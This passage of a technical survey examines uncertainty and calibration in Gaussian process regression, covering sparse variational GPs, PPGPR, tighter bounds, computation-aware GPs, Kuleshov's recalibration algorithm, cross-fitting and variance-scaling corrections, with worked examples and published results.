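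Jankowiak and colleagues trained SVGPs with 1,000 inducing points on twelve regression datasets of roughly 10,000 to over a million points. On the test data, noise accounted for most of the predictive variance. Setting S to zero, which removes all uncertainty about u, worsened the average log score by only about 0.05 nats (the unit for log scores that use natural logarithms). The training set-up may have exaggerated the effect, because they multiplied the KL term by a factor between 0.1 and 1, chosen on validation data, and a factor below 1 itself makes S smaller.

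### Overconfident or too cautious

Published results on the direction of the error are compatible, although they seem to disagree. They differ in whether they concern the function f or the observation y, whether the hyperparameters are fixed or learned, and whether they describe an average or a particular input. Jankowiak and colleagues write that SVGP predictive distributions often substantially underestimate uncertainty, yet inflated noise makes intervals wider. Travis and Ray (2023), in *Pointwise uncertainty quantification for sparse variational Gaussian process regression*, prove that a sparse posterior never has less function variance than the exact one. Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, show an SVGP with almost no function variance in a region with little data.

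Travis and Ray's inequality holds for fixed hyperparameters and for a special choice of u. Instead of function values at M locations, they use M weighted sums of the function values at the training inputs, with weights taken from the leading eigenvectors e_j of K. Let λ_j be the eigenvalues. The exact function variance is

v(x) = k(x, x) − Σ_j (e_jᵀ k(x))² / (λ_j + σ²),

where the sum has n terms. The sparse version subtracts only the first M of them. No term is negative, so leaving some out can only increase the variance.

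The inequality can fail for ordinary inducing points. Suppose there are 20 observations at a single input x, with noise variance 0.1, and one inducing point at z. The prior variance is 1 and the correlation between f(x) and f(z) is 0.5. All hyperparameters are correct and q(u) is optimal.

| | At the data, x | At the inducing point, z |
|---|---|---|
| Exact function variance | 0.005 | 0.751 |
| SVGP function variance | 0.755 | 0.020 |
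| Coverage of nominal 90% SVGP predictive intervals | nearly 100% | 26% |

The same approximation is far too cautious at x and far too confident at z. The optimal q(u) treats every outcome as a noisy measurement of 0.5 f(z), ignoring that f(x) varies around 0.5 f(z) with a variance of 0.75. After twenty outcomes, it therefore leaves almost no uncertainty about f(z), even though those outcomes provide little information about it. The mean at z is also about four times as far from zero as it should be.

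In this small example, training would move the inducing point onto the data, but Wenger and colleagues point out that inducing points are more likely to lie away from the data in higher dimensions. In their one-dimensional illustration, an inducing point lies away from the data in a sparse region, and the SVGP attributes almost all deviations from its mean there to observation noise. Because the predictive variance is the sum of the function variance and σ², the inflated σ² partly hides the missing function variance.

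### Coverage of the sparse posterior

A variance larger than the exact model's does not guarantee coverage, because the exact intervals can be too narrow. Travis and Ray calculate the coverage of credible intervals for f(x) at one input, assuming a rescaled Brownian motion prior with smoothness γ and a true function with smoothness α, both between 0 and 1. Smaller values mean rougher functions. Their result requires M to grow faster than a certain power of n, which is well below n unless α and γ are small.

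If the true function is smoother than the prior, the coverage of 90% intervals approaches 98.0%, and that of 95% intervals approaches 99.4%. If it is as smooth as the prior, coverage can approach any value between zero and these figures, depending on the function. If it is rougher, coverage approaches zero for some functions.

Their simulations use the function |x − ½|^α and focus on its sharp point, x = ½, where the function is hardest to estimate. The prior has γ = 0.5, and the table gives the coverage of nominal 90% credible intervals over 500 repetitions.

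| True smoothness | Data points | Brownian motion prior | Matérn prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.0 | 1,000 | 98% | 98% |
| α = 0.5 | 1,000 | 74% | 84% |
| α = 0.3 | 500 | 25% | 47% |

The sparse posterior, with 178 to 316 inducing variables, had the same coverage as the exact posterior in every row, so the low coverage comes from a prior that is too smooth and not from the approximation. Travis and Ray also show that the divergence between the two posteriors can grow without limit while the intervals at a single input stay almost the same. A loose ELBO therefore does not prove that the intervals are poor. Their theory assumes a fixed γ, but SVGP users learn the kernel hyperparameters from the data.

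These figures are for f. Predictive intervals are distorted much less, as in Hadji and Szábo's simulation. The noise variance was 1, and the root mean squared error in the worst row was 0.37 under the Brownian motion prior. With an error of that size in the mean, a 90% predictive interval would contain about 88% of new outcomes.

### Total variance with learned hyperparameters

The learned noise matters most for predictive intervals on real data. The results of Jankowiak and colleagues allow a rough check of the total variance. A normal forecast with constant variance equal to its mean squared test error has an average log score of ½ log(2πe × mean squared error). The table compares this value with the actual log scores (lower is better) on six of the twelve datasets, with outcomes scaled to unit variance. PPGPR is their alternative method, explained in the next part of this section.

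| Dataset | SVGP root mean squared error | Log score with constant variance | SVGP log score | PPGPR log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 0.594 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Song | 0.786 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| KEGG undirected | 0.120 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −1.80 |
| 3D road | 0.329 | 0.31 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Pol | 0.107 | −0.82 | −0.65 | −1.09 |
| Slice | 0.051 | −1.56 | −1.27 | −1.44 |

On eight of the twelve datasets, including the first four in the table, the SVGP scored within 0.03 nats of the constant-variance forecast. Together with the large share of noise in the SVGP's variance, this suggests that its total variance was about right on average and barely changed with the input. On the other four (Pol, Bike, Kin40K and Slice), the SVGP scored 0.08 to 0.29 nats worse than a constant variance of the right size. Its variance on these four was more likely too large than too small, although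 the log score can't distinguish the two. The noise equation keeps the average predictive variance above the mean squared training residual, and these datasets have little noise, so inflation matters most there.

So an SVGP can fairly be called overconfident at inputs where outcomes are hard to predict, and its function variance can be too small near badly placed inducing points, but its predictive intervals are not too narrow on average. The nearly constant variance causes the same local errors as in the earlier example with two noise levels, and a recalibration map can't remove them.

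### Training on the predictive distribution

Jankowiak and colleagues' remedy is to train the predictive distribution directly. Their parametric predictive Gaussian process regression, PPGPR, keeps the formulas for μ(x) and v(x) but maximises

Σ_i log N(y_i; μ(x_i), σ² + v(x_i)) − β KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)),

where β is a positive constant chosen on validation data. Function variance and noise variance now enter the first term in the same way. If residuals are large in one region, raising v(x) there improves the fit without widening the intervals elsewhere.

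On the twelve datasets, function variance made up most of the predictive variance. Among six methods, the main version of PPGPR had an average rank of 1.17 by log score and 1.02 by CRPS, against 4.33 and 4.21 for SVGP. It beat the strongest competitor, an SVGP variant with additional inducing points, by about 0.35 nats on average, so the density it assigned to the test outcomes was typically about 1.4 times as high. Jankowiak and colleagues also checked calibration on trip durations in three cities, using a neural network to transform the inputs. PPGPR was the best calibrated overall, and dropout, a common way to get uncertainty from neural networks, matched or outperformed SVGP.

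The new objective can make the predictive mean less accurate. It divides each squared residual by σ² + v(x_i), so an outcome in a region of high variance has little influence on the fit. Where f is difficult to learn, raising the variance can improve the objective more easily than moving the mean. The effect is strongest in PPGPR-Chol, which can produce the same predictive distributions as SVGP and differs only in training. In a comparison of SVGP, the variant with S = 0 and four versions of PPGPR, PPGPR-Chol had the best average rank by log score, 1.59, and the worst by root mean squared error, 5.38. On the Slice dataset, its error was 0.298, nearly six times SVGP's 0.051, but its log score was better by 0.45 nats.

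The main version avoids most of this damage by using separate inducing points for the mean and the variance, which roughly doubles the computation and storage. Its average rank by squared error in the same comparison was 1.82, better than SVGP's 2.36. It is therefore a better choice than PPGPR-Chol when accurate point predictions are needed as well as good intervals.

In PPGPR, v(x) also includes noise that varies with the input, as well as uncertainty about f, and more data will not remove that noise. PPGPR had a better log score than exact Gaussian process regression on most of the datasets where both could run, and Jankowiak and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it can represent varying noise. A faithful approximation to exact regression would not have this advantage, so PPGPR is better understood as a different model. Its v(x) may be a poor guide to where new observations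 would be most informative, and its σ², like FITC's, tends to be too small.

### Tighter bounds

Two papers from 2025 keep the variational approach but reduce the gap between the ELBO and the log marginal likelihood. Titsias (2025), in *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, and Bui, Ashman and Turner (2025), in *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes*, arrive at the same bound for regression. The standard SVGP assumes that, once u is known, the training outcomes provide no further information about f. Its distribution for f(x_i) given u therefore has the prior variance d(x_i). The new approximation multiplies this variance by σ²/(σ² + d(x_i)), to reflect what y_i adds. In the ELBO only one term changes:

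standard bound: −½ Σ_i d(x_i)/σ²

new bound: −½ Σ_i log(1 + d(x_i)/σ²)

Since log(1 + t) is less than t for every positive t, the new bound is at least as high. The difference is small where the inducing points represent f well and large where they don't. At a training point with d(x_i) = σ² the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and with d(x_i) = 10σ² it falls from 5 to 1.2.

The right-hand side of the equation for the learned noise then contains d(x_i)σ²/(σ² + d(x_i)), which can never exceed σ², instead of d(x_i). If the function variance of 0.01 in the earlier example comes entirely from d(x), and d(x) is the same at all training inputs, the learned noise falls only from 0.050 to 0.048. If d(x) is instead 0.1 at a tenth of the inputs and zero elsewhere, the learned noise falls to 0.043. These figures keep the residuals at 0.04, but in practice the mean and the kernel would change too.

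Bui and colleagues fitted both bounds to a one-dimensional dataset with five inducing points. Compared with the standard bound, the new one lowered the learned noise from 0.126 to 0.115 and raised the learned kernel variance from 0.087 to 0.107, so it attributed more of the variation to f. Titsias compared the bounds with exact training on three datasets of about 10,000 points. On Pol and Bike, the new bound's noise estimates were closer to the exact model's. On Elevators, 1,024 inducing points were enough for all methods to agree. The table shows the average test log-likelihood, the negative of the log score, so higher is better.

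| | Pol | Bike | Elevators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 1.089 | 3.105 | −0.386 |
| Standard bound, M = 1,024 | 0.821 | 2.176 | −0.387 |
| New bound, M = 1,024 | 0.920 | 2.326 | −0.387 |
| Standard bound, M = 2,048 | 0.958 | 2.337 | −0.387 |
| New bound, M = 2,048 | 0.998 | 2.511 | −0.387 |

With 1,024 inducing points, the new bound closed 37% of the gap to the exact model on Pol and 16% on Bike. This gave most of the benefit of doubling the number of inducing points, without the extra computation.

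Improvements on larger datasets were smaller. Titsias trained on eight larger datasets with minibatches. The log-likelihood with 1,024 inducing points rose from 0.108 to 0.152 on Kin40K, but it changed by less than 0.01 on the other seven. Bui and colleagues used a partly different set of eight datasets and report clear gains on three and equal or slightly better results on the other five.

In principle the new approximation also changes the predictive variance, but computing the change exactly at a new input is slow. When Bui and colleagues left it out on three small datasets, the log-likelihood hardly changed, and on the largest dataset the time fell from 21 seconds to 0.05 seconds. They therefore used the standard formula in their other experiments, and attribute the gains to better hyperparameters and a better q(u). The new bound changes only one term and adds no computation, so there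 is little reason to keep the standard bound for regression. Neither paper measured coverage, though. The new bound reduces the inflation of the noise, but it keeps σ² constant and still divides squared residuals by σ² alone, so the intervals don't adapt to noise that varies.

### Computation-aware Gaussian processes

Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, start from the view that limited computation is a source of uncertainty, just as limited data are. Their method uses only i weighted sums of the training outcomes. If the columns of an n × i matrix A contain the weights, the function variance is

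v_A(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ A (Aᵀ(K + σ²I)A)⁻¹ Aᵀ k(x).

This is the exact posterior variance given only the i sums. Because having less data never reduces the variance in this model, v_A(x) is at least the variance given all the outcomes, for any choice of weights. The difference between the two is the computational uncertainty, which disappears when i reaches n. In the example with 20 observations at one input, this lower bound rules out the SVGP's near-zero variance at z.

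The original method took time proportional to n² and left open how to learn the hyperparameters. In their 2024 paper, Wenger and colleagues let each outcome contribute to only one of the sums, which makes the running time linear in n, and they learn the weights together with the hyperparameters. The training objective is again an evidence lower bound, with the function variance divided by 2σ² as a penalty. The guarantee, which holds for fixed hyperparameters, therefore does not rule out inflated noise. In their experiments, however, the method generally learned less noise than SVGP.

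With 512 weighted sums against SVGP's 1,024 inducing points, the computation-aware method matched or beat SVGP on most of six datasets. The clearest gain was on 391,387 points from a road network, where the log score improved from 0.15 with SVGP to −0.29 and the root mean squared error fell from 0.28 to 0.16. On 1.8 million measurements of household electricity use, the two methods had almost identical log scores. A batch variational method that uses all the data at each step did much better than both on the Bike dataset, where its log score was −3.02, compared with −2.44 for the computation-aware method and −2.26 for SVGP.

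The only direct evidence on calibration comes from the electricity dataset, where the computation-aware method's 95% intervals had coverage closer to 95% after training. Wenger and colleagues suggest that their method overestimates uncertainty while SVGP tends to be overconfident. But their measure is the absolute gap between nominal and actual coverage, which doesn't show whether either method's intervals were too narrow or too wide. The computation-aware method can't train on minibatches, so with more than a million data points it needs larger graphics processors than SVGP.

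## Kuleshov's recalibration algorithm

The methods in the previous section change how a model is trained. Kuleshov and colleagues leave the trained model as it is and correct its predicted probabilities. Their algorithm uses only the predictive distributions F_x, so it works equally well for an SVGP, an exact Gaussian process or a neural network. Given a calibration set of T data points, it has four steps:

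1. Compute the PIT value z_t = F_{x_t}(y_t) of every calibration point.
2. For each z_t, compute P̂(z_t), the share of the T PIT values that are at or below z_t.
3. Fit an increasing function R from [0, 1] to [0, 1] to the pairs (z_t, P̂(z_t)).
4. For a new input x, forecast R(F_x(y)) in place of F_x(y).

Suppose only 80 of 100 calibration outcomes fall below their predicted 95% quantiles. Then R(0.95) = 0.80, and the old 95% quantile becomes the 80% quantile of the corrected forecast. In general, the corrected quantile at level p is the old quantile at level R⁻¹(p).

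### Why the corrected PIT values are uniform

With unlimited data, P̂ converges to the true recalibration map R(p) = P(F_X(Y) ≤ p), which is the cumulative distribution function of the PIT values. Write Z for F_X(Y), and assume that R is continuous and strictly increasing. Then

P(R(Z) ≤ p) = P(Z ≤ R⁻¹(p)) (because R is increasing)

= R(R⁻¹(p)) = p (by the definition of R).

R(Z) is the PIT value of the corrected forecast, so the corrected forecast is probabilistically calibrated. Kuleshov and colleagues state this result without proof, but a short proof appears in several later papers, including *Quantile Regularization* by Utpala and Rai (2020) and *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* by Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023).

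The proof holds even for a poor model, but new data must come from the same distribution as the data that define R. R must also be continuous. If a positive share of outcomes have exactly the same PIT value, R jumps there and R(Z) is no longer uniform.

### Isotonic regression has nothing to smooth

For step 3, Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing sequence of fitted values with the smallest sum of squared differences from the targets. The method was already popular for correcting classifiers, where the targets are zeros and ones in mixed order and the fit has to average neighbouring points until the sequence no longer decreases.

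This averaging never happens in regression. When the PIT values are sorted so that z₍₁₎ < … < z₍T₎, the target for the k-th value is P̂(z₍k₎) = k/T. These targets already increase, so isotonic regression returns them unchanged, with zero error. As Utpala and Rai point out, the fitted map passes through every point. It is the empirical distribution of the PIT values, which one can compute by sorting and counting.

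The only choice left is how to fill the gaps between the points. Keeping R constant until the next PIT value gives a step function, but some software connects the points with straight lines instead. The difference matters with ten calibration points and is negligible with thousands.

### An example with ten points

Suppose that the calibration set gives the following ten PIT values:

| PIT value (old level) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
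|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (corrected level) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

An outcome falls inside the model's central 90% interval when its PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95. Only six of the ten outcomes do, with two below the interval and two above it, so the model looks overconfident.

The corrected 80% interval runs from the corrected 10% quantile to the corrected 90% quantile. In the table, these are the original quantiles at levels 0.01 and 0.97. For a Gaussian predictive distribution, the interval therefore extends from 2.33 standard deviations below the mean to 1.88 above it, whereas the original interval extended 1.28 on either side. A temperature forecast with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C now has an 80% interval from 15.3 to 23.8 °C instead of 17.4 to 22.6 °C.

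The lopsided shape is an artefact of the step function. Dheur and Ben Taieb also consider a map that assigns z₍k₎ the level k/(T + 1) and joins the points with straight lines. For these ten values, it puts the ends of the 80% interval at old levels 0.012 and 0.988, or 2.26 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Switching from the step function to this map moves the upper end by almost 0.4 standard deviations.

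Ten points are too few to correct a 90% interval. The correction requires the 5% and 95% quantiles of the PIT distribution, but the step function jumps from 0 to 0.1 at the smallest PIT value, so its 5% and 10% quantiles are the same. If the data are exchangeable, a new PIT value is equally likely to fall in any of the eleven gaps that the ten values leave between 0 and 1. The interval from the smallest to the largest value therefore has an average coverage of 9/11, or about 82%, and a wider interval requires a guess about regions with no data. With 19 points, each outer gap has an average probability of 5%, but each end of the interval then depends on a single observation.

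The same count shows that the corrected 80% interval is still too narrow. It spans eight of the eleven gaps, so its coverage averages 73%. Conformal methods, described in the next section, correct for this.

### What the map changes

R only relabels quantiles. For a Gaussian forecast with mean m(x) and predictive standard deviation s(x), the PIT value depends only on the standardised error (y − m(x))/s(x), so recalibration amounts to replacing the standard normal distribution with the empirical distribution of the standardised errors in the calibration set. Every corrected quantile has the form m(x) + c_p s(x), where c_p is the same at all inputs. If the model's interval at one input is twice as wide as at another, it stays twice as wide after recalibration. Two inputs with the same predictive distribution get the same correction, even if the model is overconfident at one and too cautious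 at the other.

Kuleshov and colleagues note that the algorithm does not need a probabilistic model. R can be fitted to any increasing function of y in place of F_x(y), such as the plain error y − m(x). Using the plain error gives intervals that are calibrated but have the same width everywhere. Dividing the error by an estimate of s(x) gives sharper forecasts if the estimate is informative, so a good function variance is still useful.

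The map can also move the centre of the forecast. In the ten-point example, the corrected distribution consists of ten equally likely values. Its standard deviation is 1.55 times the original, its mean is higher by 0.03 original standard deviations, and its median is lower by 0.23. Kuleshov and colleagues argue that recalibration preserves the accuracy of point estimates, and that a recalibrated median gets worse only if there is too little calibration data or the data distribution shifts.

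That is not true in general. Suppose half of the inputs have correct Gaussian forecasts with a standard deviation of 10, and the other half have Gaussian forecasts with the correct standard deviation of 1 but means that are 1 too low. The true R raises the median by half a standard deviation at every input. This halves the bias in the second group but introduces a bias of 5 in the first, and the overall mean absolute error rises from 4.57 to 4.93. The claim holds if the standardised errors have the same distribution at every input. Otherwise, it may be safer to keep the original mean or median as the point forecast and use the corrected distribution only for intervals.

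The algorithm may not improve overall scores either. In *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, Wessel and Allen (2026) applied it to forecasts of German electricity prices that were already close to calibrated. The calibration error fell from 0.0009 to 0.0008, but the average CRPS worsened slightly, from 2.65 to 2.67 euros per megawatt-hour.

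If R is a step function, so is R(F_x(y)), and the corrected forecast has no density and therefore no log score. Intervals, samples and the CRPS can still be computed. A piecewise linear R does give a density, which is the original density multiplied by the slope of R at F_x(y), but it is very uneven. In the ten-point example, the slope is 4.5 between the levels 0.01 and 0.03 and 0.36 between 0.58 and 0.83.

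Dheur and Ben Taieb compared such maps for neural networks on 57 datasets. The straight-line map made log scores significantly worse. They also replaced each step with a smooth S-shaped curve, which improved calibration without a large loss in log score. With their setting, however, the smooth curve for the ten-point example starts at 0.03 instead of 0, so 3% of the probability is missing from the lower tail. *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (2024) adjusts the smoothed map for the limits at 0 and 1, which often improves the log score as well.

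### Earlier versions of the idea

Kuleshov and colleagues present their algorithm as an extension of Platt scaling, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve. Economists already had the same correction for regression. Diebold, Hahn and Tay (1999), in *Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation And Calibration In Financial Risk Management*, give conditions under which it can improve deficient forecasts. Their working paper of the previous year, *Real-Time Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation and Calibration*, writes it in terms of densities. If q is the density of the PIT values, the corrected forecast density is

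q(F_x(y)) f_x(y),

which is the derivative of R(F_x(y)). The working paper also gives the cumulative version, with the empirical distribution of past PIT values as the map. Graziani, Rosner and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts*, describe the 2018 procedure as equivalent to this one.

Diebold and colleagues preferred the cumulative version for their corrections, partly because it doesn't require choosing how much to smooth. They also warned that a standard kernel estimate of q averages only about half the true density at 0 and 1. Errors there affect the most extreme outcomes, which matter most in risk management.

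In a footnote, Kuleshov et al. trace the basic idea back at least to Fackler and King's *Calibration of Option-Based Probability Assessments in Agricultural Commodity Markets* (1990), which tested the price distributions implied by option prices. These distributions were reliable for corn and live cattle, but they overstated the volatility of soybean prices and were centred too low for hogs.

Diebold and colleagues also state when the correction recovers the true distribution of each outcome, and not just calibration on average. The PIT values must all have the same distribution and be independent of each other and of the information behind the forecast. They prove that this holds if the model has the right mean and standard deviation for every outcome and is wrong only about the shape. One can then forecast the changing volatility of exchange rates as if returns were normal, and estimate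 the actual shape from past PIT values. The earlier example with heavy-tailed noise meets this condition, but the one with two noise levels does not.

In 2018, the same year as Kuleshov's paper, Song, Kull and Flach proposed a more demanding goal in *Non-Parametric Calibration of Probabilistic Regression*, which is that outcomes should follow the predicted distribution within each group of inputs that receive the same prediction. Meeting this goal requires a correction that depends on the whole predicted distribution, not just the level F_x(y).

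### The 2018 experiments

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight standard datasets with 194 to 8,192 examples. They used Bayesian linear regression and a neural network, and estimated the network's uncertainty with dropout, by switching off random units and measuring how much the predictions varied. The table gives the calibration error on the test data, averaged over five random splits.

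| Dataset | Linear, before | Linear, after | Network, before | Network, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpg | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.021 |
| auto | 0.175 | 0.029 | 0.205 | 0.017 |
| crime | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.015 |
| kinematics | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| stocks | 0.163 | 0.052 | 0.183 | 0.024 |
| cpu | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.163 | 0.065 |
| bank | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.134 | 0.057 |
| wine | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 0.028 |

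The neural network improved on all eight datasets, and its average error fell from 0.125 to 0.030. Linear regression's error fell on six datasets and rose on mpg and bank. The paper gives no standard errors, and these increases may be due to chance. With 100 test points, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an average error of about 0.017 over the levels 10%, 20%, …, 90%. Wessel and Allen repeated the experiment on ten datasets, including one called bank, where linear regression's error fell from 0.012 to 0.002. The starting error was much lower than in 2018, so the data or the set-up must have differed.

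The recalibrated network also had a lower calibration error on every dataset than both an ensemble of five networks and a version of dropout that learns its own dropout rates. The comparison shows that recalibration improved calibration more than a better network did. Kuleshov and colleagues did not recalibrate the other two methods, so it does not show which network is best after recalibration.

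In the first of two larger tests, a network estimated depth at each pixel in photographs, and recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.055 to 0.024. In the second, a recurrent network forecast daily sales of one grocery item in four stores. The original 90% interval missed most of the outcomes, and the recalibrated one contained about 90% of them.

An agent then used the sales forecasts to order an item with a shelf life of five days in a simulated inventory problem. The average profit per store was $61,690 with the recalibrated forecasts, $60,894 with the ensemble and $60,082 with the learned dropout rates. The advantage over the ensemble is only 1.3%. The results also omit the same network without recalibration, which would be the most informative comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to recalibration.

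### Why reusing the training data is unsafe

In these experiments, Kuleshov and colleagues fitted R on the training set, against their own advice. With a Gaussian process, this can shrink intervals that were correct, even if the model is exactly right. As noted earlier, the expected squared residual at a training point is σ² − v(x), which is less than the predictive variance σ² + v(x). The training PIT values therefore cluster around 0.5, as they would if the intervals were too wide, so R narrows them.

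If v(x) is the same at all training points, one can calculate the coverage of the "corrected" 90% intervals for new outcomes:

| v/σ² at the training points | Coverage after recalibration on training data |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 29% |

Adding data does not help if the ratio stays the same, because the map still converges to the wrong function. For linear regression with a vague prior, the average ratio is the number of coefficients divided by the number of training points. With 10 coefficients and 1,000 points, the ratio is 0.01 and coverage falls by only 0.3 percentage points. This may be why linear regression did so well in 2018. An SVGP that attributes most of its variance to noise is also fairly safe, but a Gaussian process that follows its training data closely is not.

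The procedure fails if a Gaussian process interpolates noise-free data. The predictive distribution at a training input puts all its probability on the observed outcome, so every PIT value equals 1. The empirical map is then 0 at every level below 1, and the recalibrated forecast at a new input gives probability zero to every finite range of outcomes. Software often adds a tiny noise variance for numerical stability, which changes the PIT values, but they still contain no information about errors at new inputs.

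Experiments confirm that the damage depends on the model. Utpala and Rai found that isotonic recalibration increased the calibration error on five of ten datasets for dropout networks and on seven of ten for ensembles. They attribute this to overfitting on small datasets, but one of the increases occurred on a dataset with 8,192 examples, where recalibration raised the ensemble's error from 1.2% to 19.1% while cutting the dropout network's from 12.4% to 0.5%. A map fitted to thousands of points has far too little random error to explain such an increase. This pattern would arise if they fitted the map on the training data, as Kuleshov and colleagues had, and the ensemble's predictions followed the training outcomes more closely than the dropout network's did.

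*Calibrated Multiple-Output Quantile Regression with Representation Learning* (2021) directly tested the reuse of training data. It adjusted three methods to have exactly 90% coverage on the training sets of two real datasets. On new data, coverage fell to 86–89% for one dataset and 76–88% for the other.

Wessel and Allen fitted the map once on the training data and once on a held-out 30% of those data, capped at 2,000 points. For linear regression, reusing the training data gave a lower test error on nine of ten datasets, presumably because both the model and the map had more data. For dropout networks, the test errors differed by at most about 0.005 on nine datasets. On the tenth, a set of 2,930 house sales, reuse reduced the error only from 0.130 to 0.080, while the held-out map reduced it from 0.069 to 0.004. Reuse is therefore often harmless and sometimes slightly better, but one cannot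 tell from the training data alone when it will fail.

A theorem for classifiers in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) likewise shows that reusing the training data adds a bias term that reflects how far the model has overfitted them. Later regression methods accordingly hold data out. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021), which Kuleshov co-wrote, defines recalibration as fitting R on a calibration set. *Probabilistic Calibration by Design* recalibrates the forecasts on every batch during training, but still finishes with a separate calibration set because the model has already been trained on those batches.

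Dheur and Ben Taieb provide the best evidence for the algorithm as Kuleshov and colleagues recommend it. They set aside 15% of each of their 57 datasets for calibration, and corrections fitted on these data improved calibration significantly more than methods that penalise miscalibration during training.

### Cross-fitting

When data are too scarce for a separate calibration set, one can use the K-fold scheme that Kuleshov and colleagues suggest. Every data point then contributes to both training and calibration, but each of the K models is corrected using only the fold it was not trained on. Training takes K times as much computation as it would for a single model.

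Averaging the K corrected distributions at prediction time makes the intervals slightly too wide. Suppose that each model's predictive variance V matches its mean squared error, and that the K means vary around their average with variance D. The averaged distribution then has variance V + D, but its mean has a mean squared error of V − D because some of the individual errors cancel. If D is 5% of V, the intervals are about 5% too wide. This error is conservative, and it is small when the dataset is large enough that the K means are close together.

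One can avoid the averaging by using the K models only to compute PIT values, so that each data point has a PIT value from a model that was not trained on it. One then fits a single map to all these values and applies it to a final model trained on the whole dataset. The weakness is that the map is fitted to PIT values from models trained on slightly less data than the final one.

For an exact Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters, this is possible without any retraining, even if every fold contains a single point. With C = K + σ²I, where K is again the kernel matrix, and a prior mean of zero, the PIT value of point i under the model fitted to all the other points is

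z_i = Φ( [C⁻¹y]_i / √[C⁻¹]_ii ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and y is the vector of training outcomes. The matrix C⁻¹ is already needed for ordinary predictions. The hyperparameters have still been chosen using all the outcomes, so the PIT values are not completely clean, but this matters much less than letting the mean follow each outcome.

Cross-fitting can also be limited to the map. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a guide to correcting a classifier's confidence scores, keeps the model fixed, fits the map on four folds, applies it to the fifth and rotates, so that every corrected score comes from a map fitted without that item. This estimates how well the map works on items it was not fitted to, without a separate test set. It does not help if the model itself was trained on the same items.

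SVGP users rarely need any of these schemes. With a million data points, a calibration set of 10,000 takes only 1% of the training data.

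## Other ways to recalibrate a regression model

Kuleshov's algorithm corrects every quantile separately and assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. Several other methods also aim at calibration on average over inputs. Some change only the variance, which needs less data. Others also change how interval widths vary between inputs, or build the correction into training.

### One factor on the variance

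The simplest correction multiplies every predictive variance by the same number α and keeps the means. Let r_t = (y_t − m(x_t))/s(x_t) be the standardised errors on a calibration set of T points, where s(x) is the predictive standard deviation. With the new variances, the average log score of Gaussian forecasts is

½ log α + (1/2α) × (average of r_t²) + terms without α.

Setting the derivative to zero gives α = average of r_t². Every interval becomes √α times as wide.

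In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) found that their scaling method performed as well as much more complex corrections on a synthetic problem and on the boxes that object detectors draw around objects in photographs. The formula for α comes from *Leveraging Locality and Robustness to Achieve Massively Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, in which Allison, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) predict each outcome with a Gaussian process fitted to the 400 training points nearest the new input. As the training set grows, these neighbours get closer to the input. The kernel then hardly affects the predictions, and the average of r² approaches the true noise variance divided by the assumed one. In that limit, only the noise variance parameter can make the predictive variance wrong, so a single factor corrects it.

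Allison and colleagues recommend the same step for SVGPs. On seven test sets, an uncorrected SVGP with 1,024 inducing points had an average r² between 0.86 and 0.99. The correction would therefore narrow its intervals by at most 7%, which fits the earlier evidence that SVGP predictive intervals are not too narrow on average. Allison and colleagues' own method, corrected with 1,000 calibration points, had averages between 0.97 and 1.08.

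Because α is an average of squares, a few outliers can distort it. With normal errors, α estimated from 1,000 points would have a standard error of about 4.5%. On the largest dataset, household electricity use, the average of r² after correction had a standard deviation of 0.21 across three random splits, which suggests heavy tails.

A single factor also can't correct the shape of the distribution. In the earlier example with Student t noise, the fitted variance already equals the true noise variance, so α is 1 and the 50% interval still covers 67% of outcomes. Correct 50%, 90% and 99% intervals would be 0.65, 0.83 and 1.31 times as wide. A single factor can't correct bias either. If every forecast is one standard deviation too low but has the right variance, α is 2 and the coverage of the 90% interval rises from 74% to 91%. Almost all misses are still above the interval, which is now 41%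 wider than necessary. Kuleshov's map would move the interval up without widening it.

Instead of multiplying the variance, one can add a constant to it. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2022), in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Vecchia Approximations of Gaussian Processes*, choose the constant that maximises the probability of held-out outcomes. If the variances at two inputs are 0.01 and 0.04, adding 0.03 reduces the ratio of the interval widths from 2 to 1.3. Adding a constant is the right correction for a model that underestimates the observation noise variance. But Jimenez and Katzfuss allow only positive constants, so their method can't reduce the inflated noise variance of an SVGP.

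### Smooth and parametric maps

Dheur and Ben Taieb smooth Kuleshov's map by replacing each step with an S-shaped logistic curve. In a later version, the curve at each PIT value has a standard deviation of bT^(−1/5), where the user chooses b. Increasing the amount of data T a hundredfold narrows the curves by a factor of only 2.5. The smoothing puts some probability below 0 or above 1, and *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* folds it back at the boundary, so that the density at −0.01 is added to the density at 0.01.

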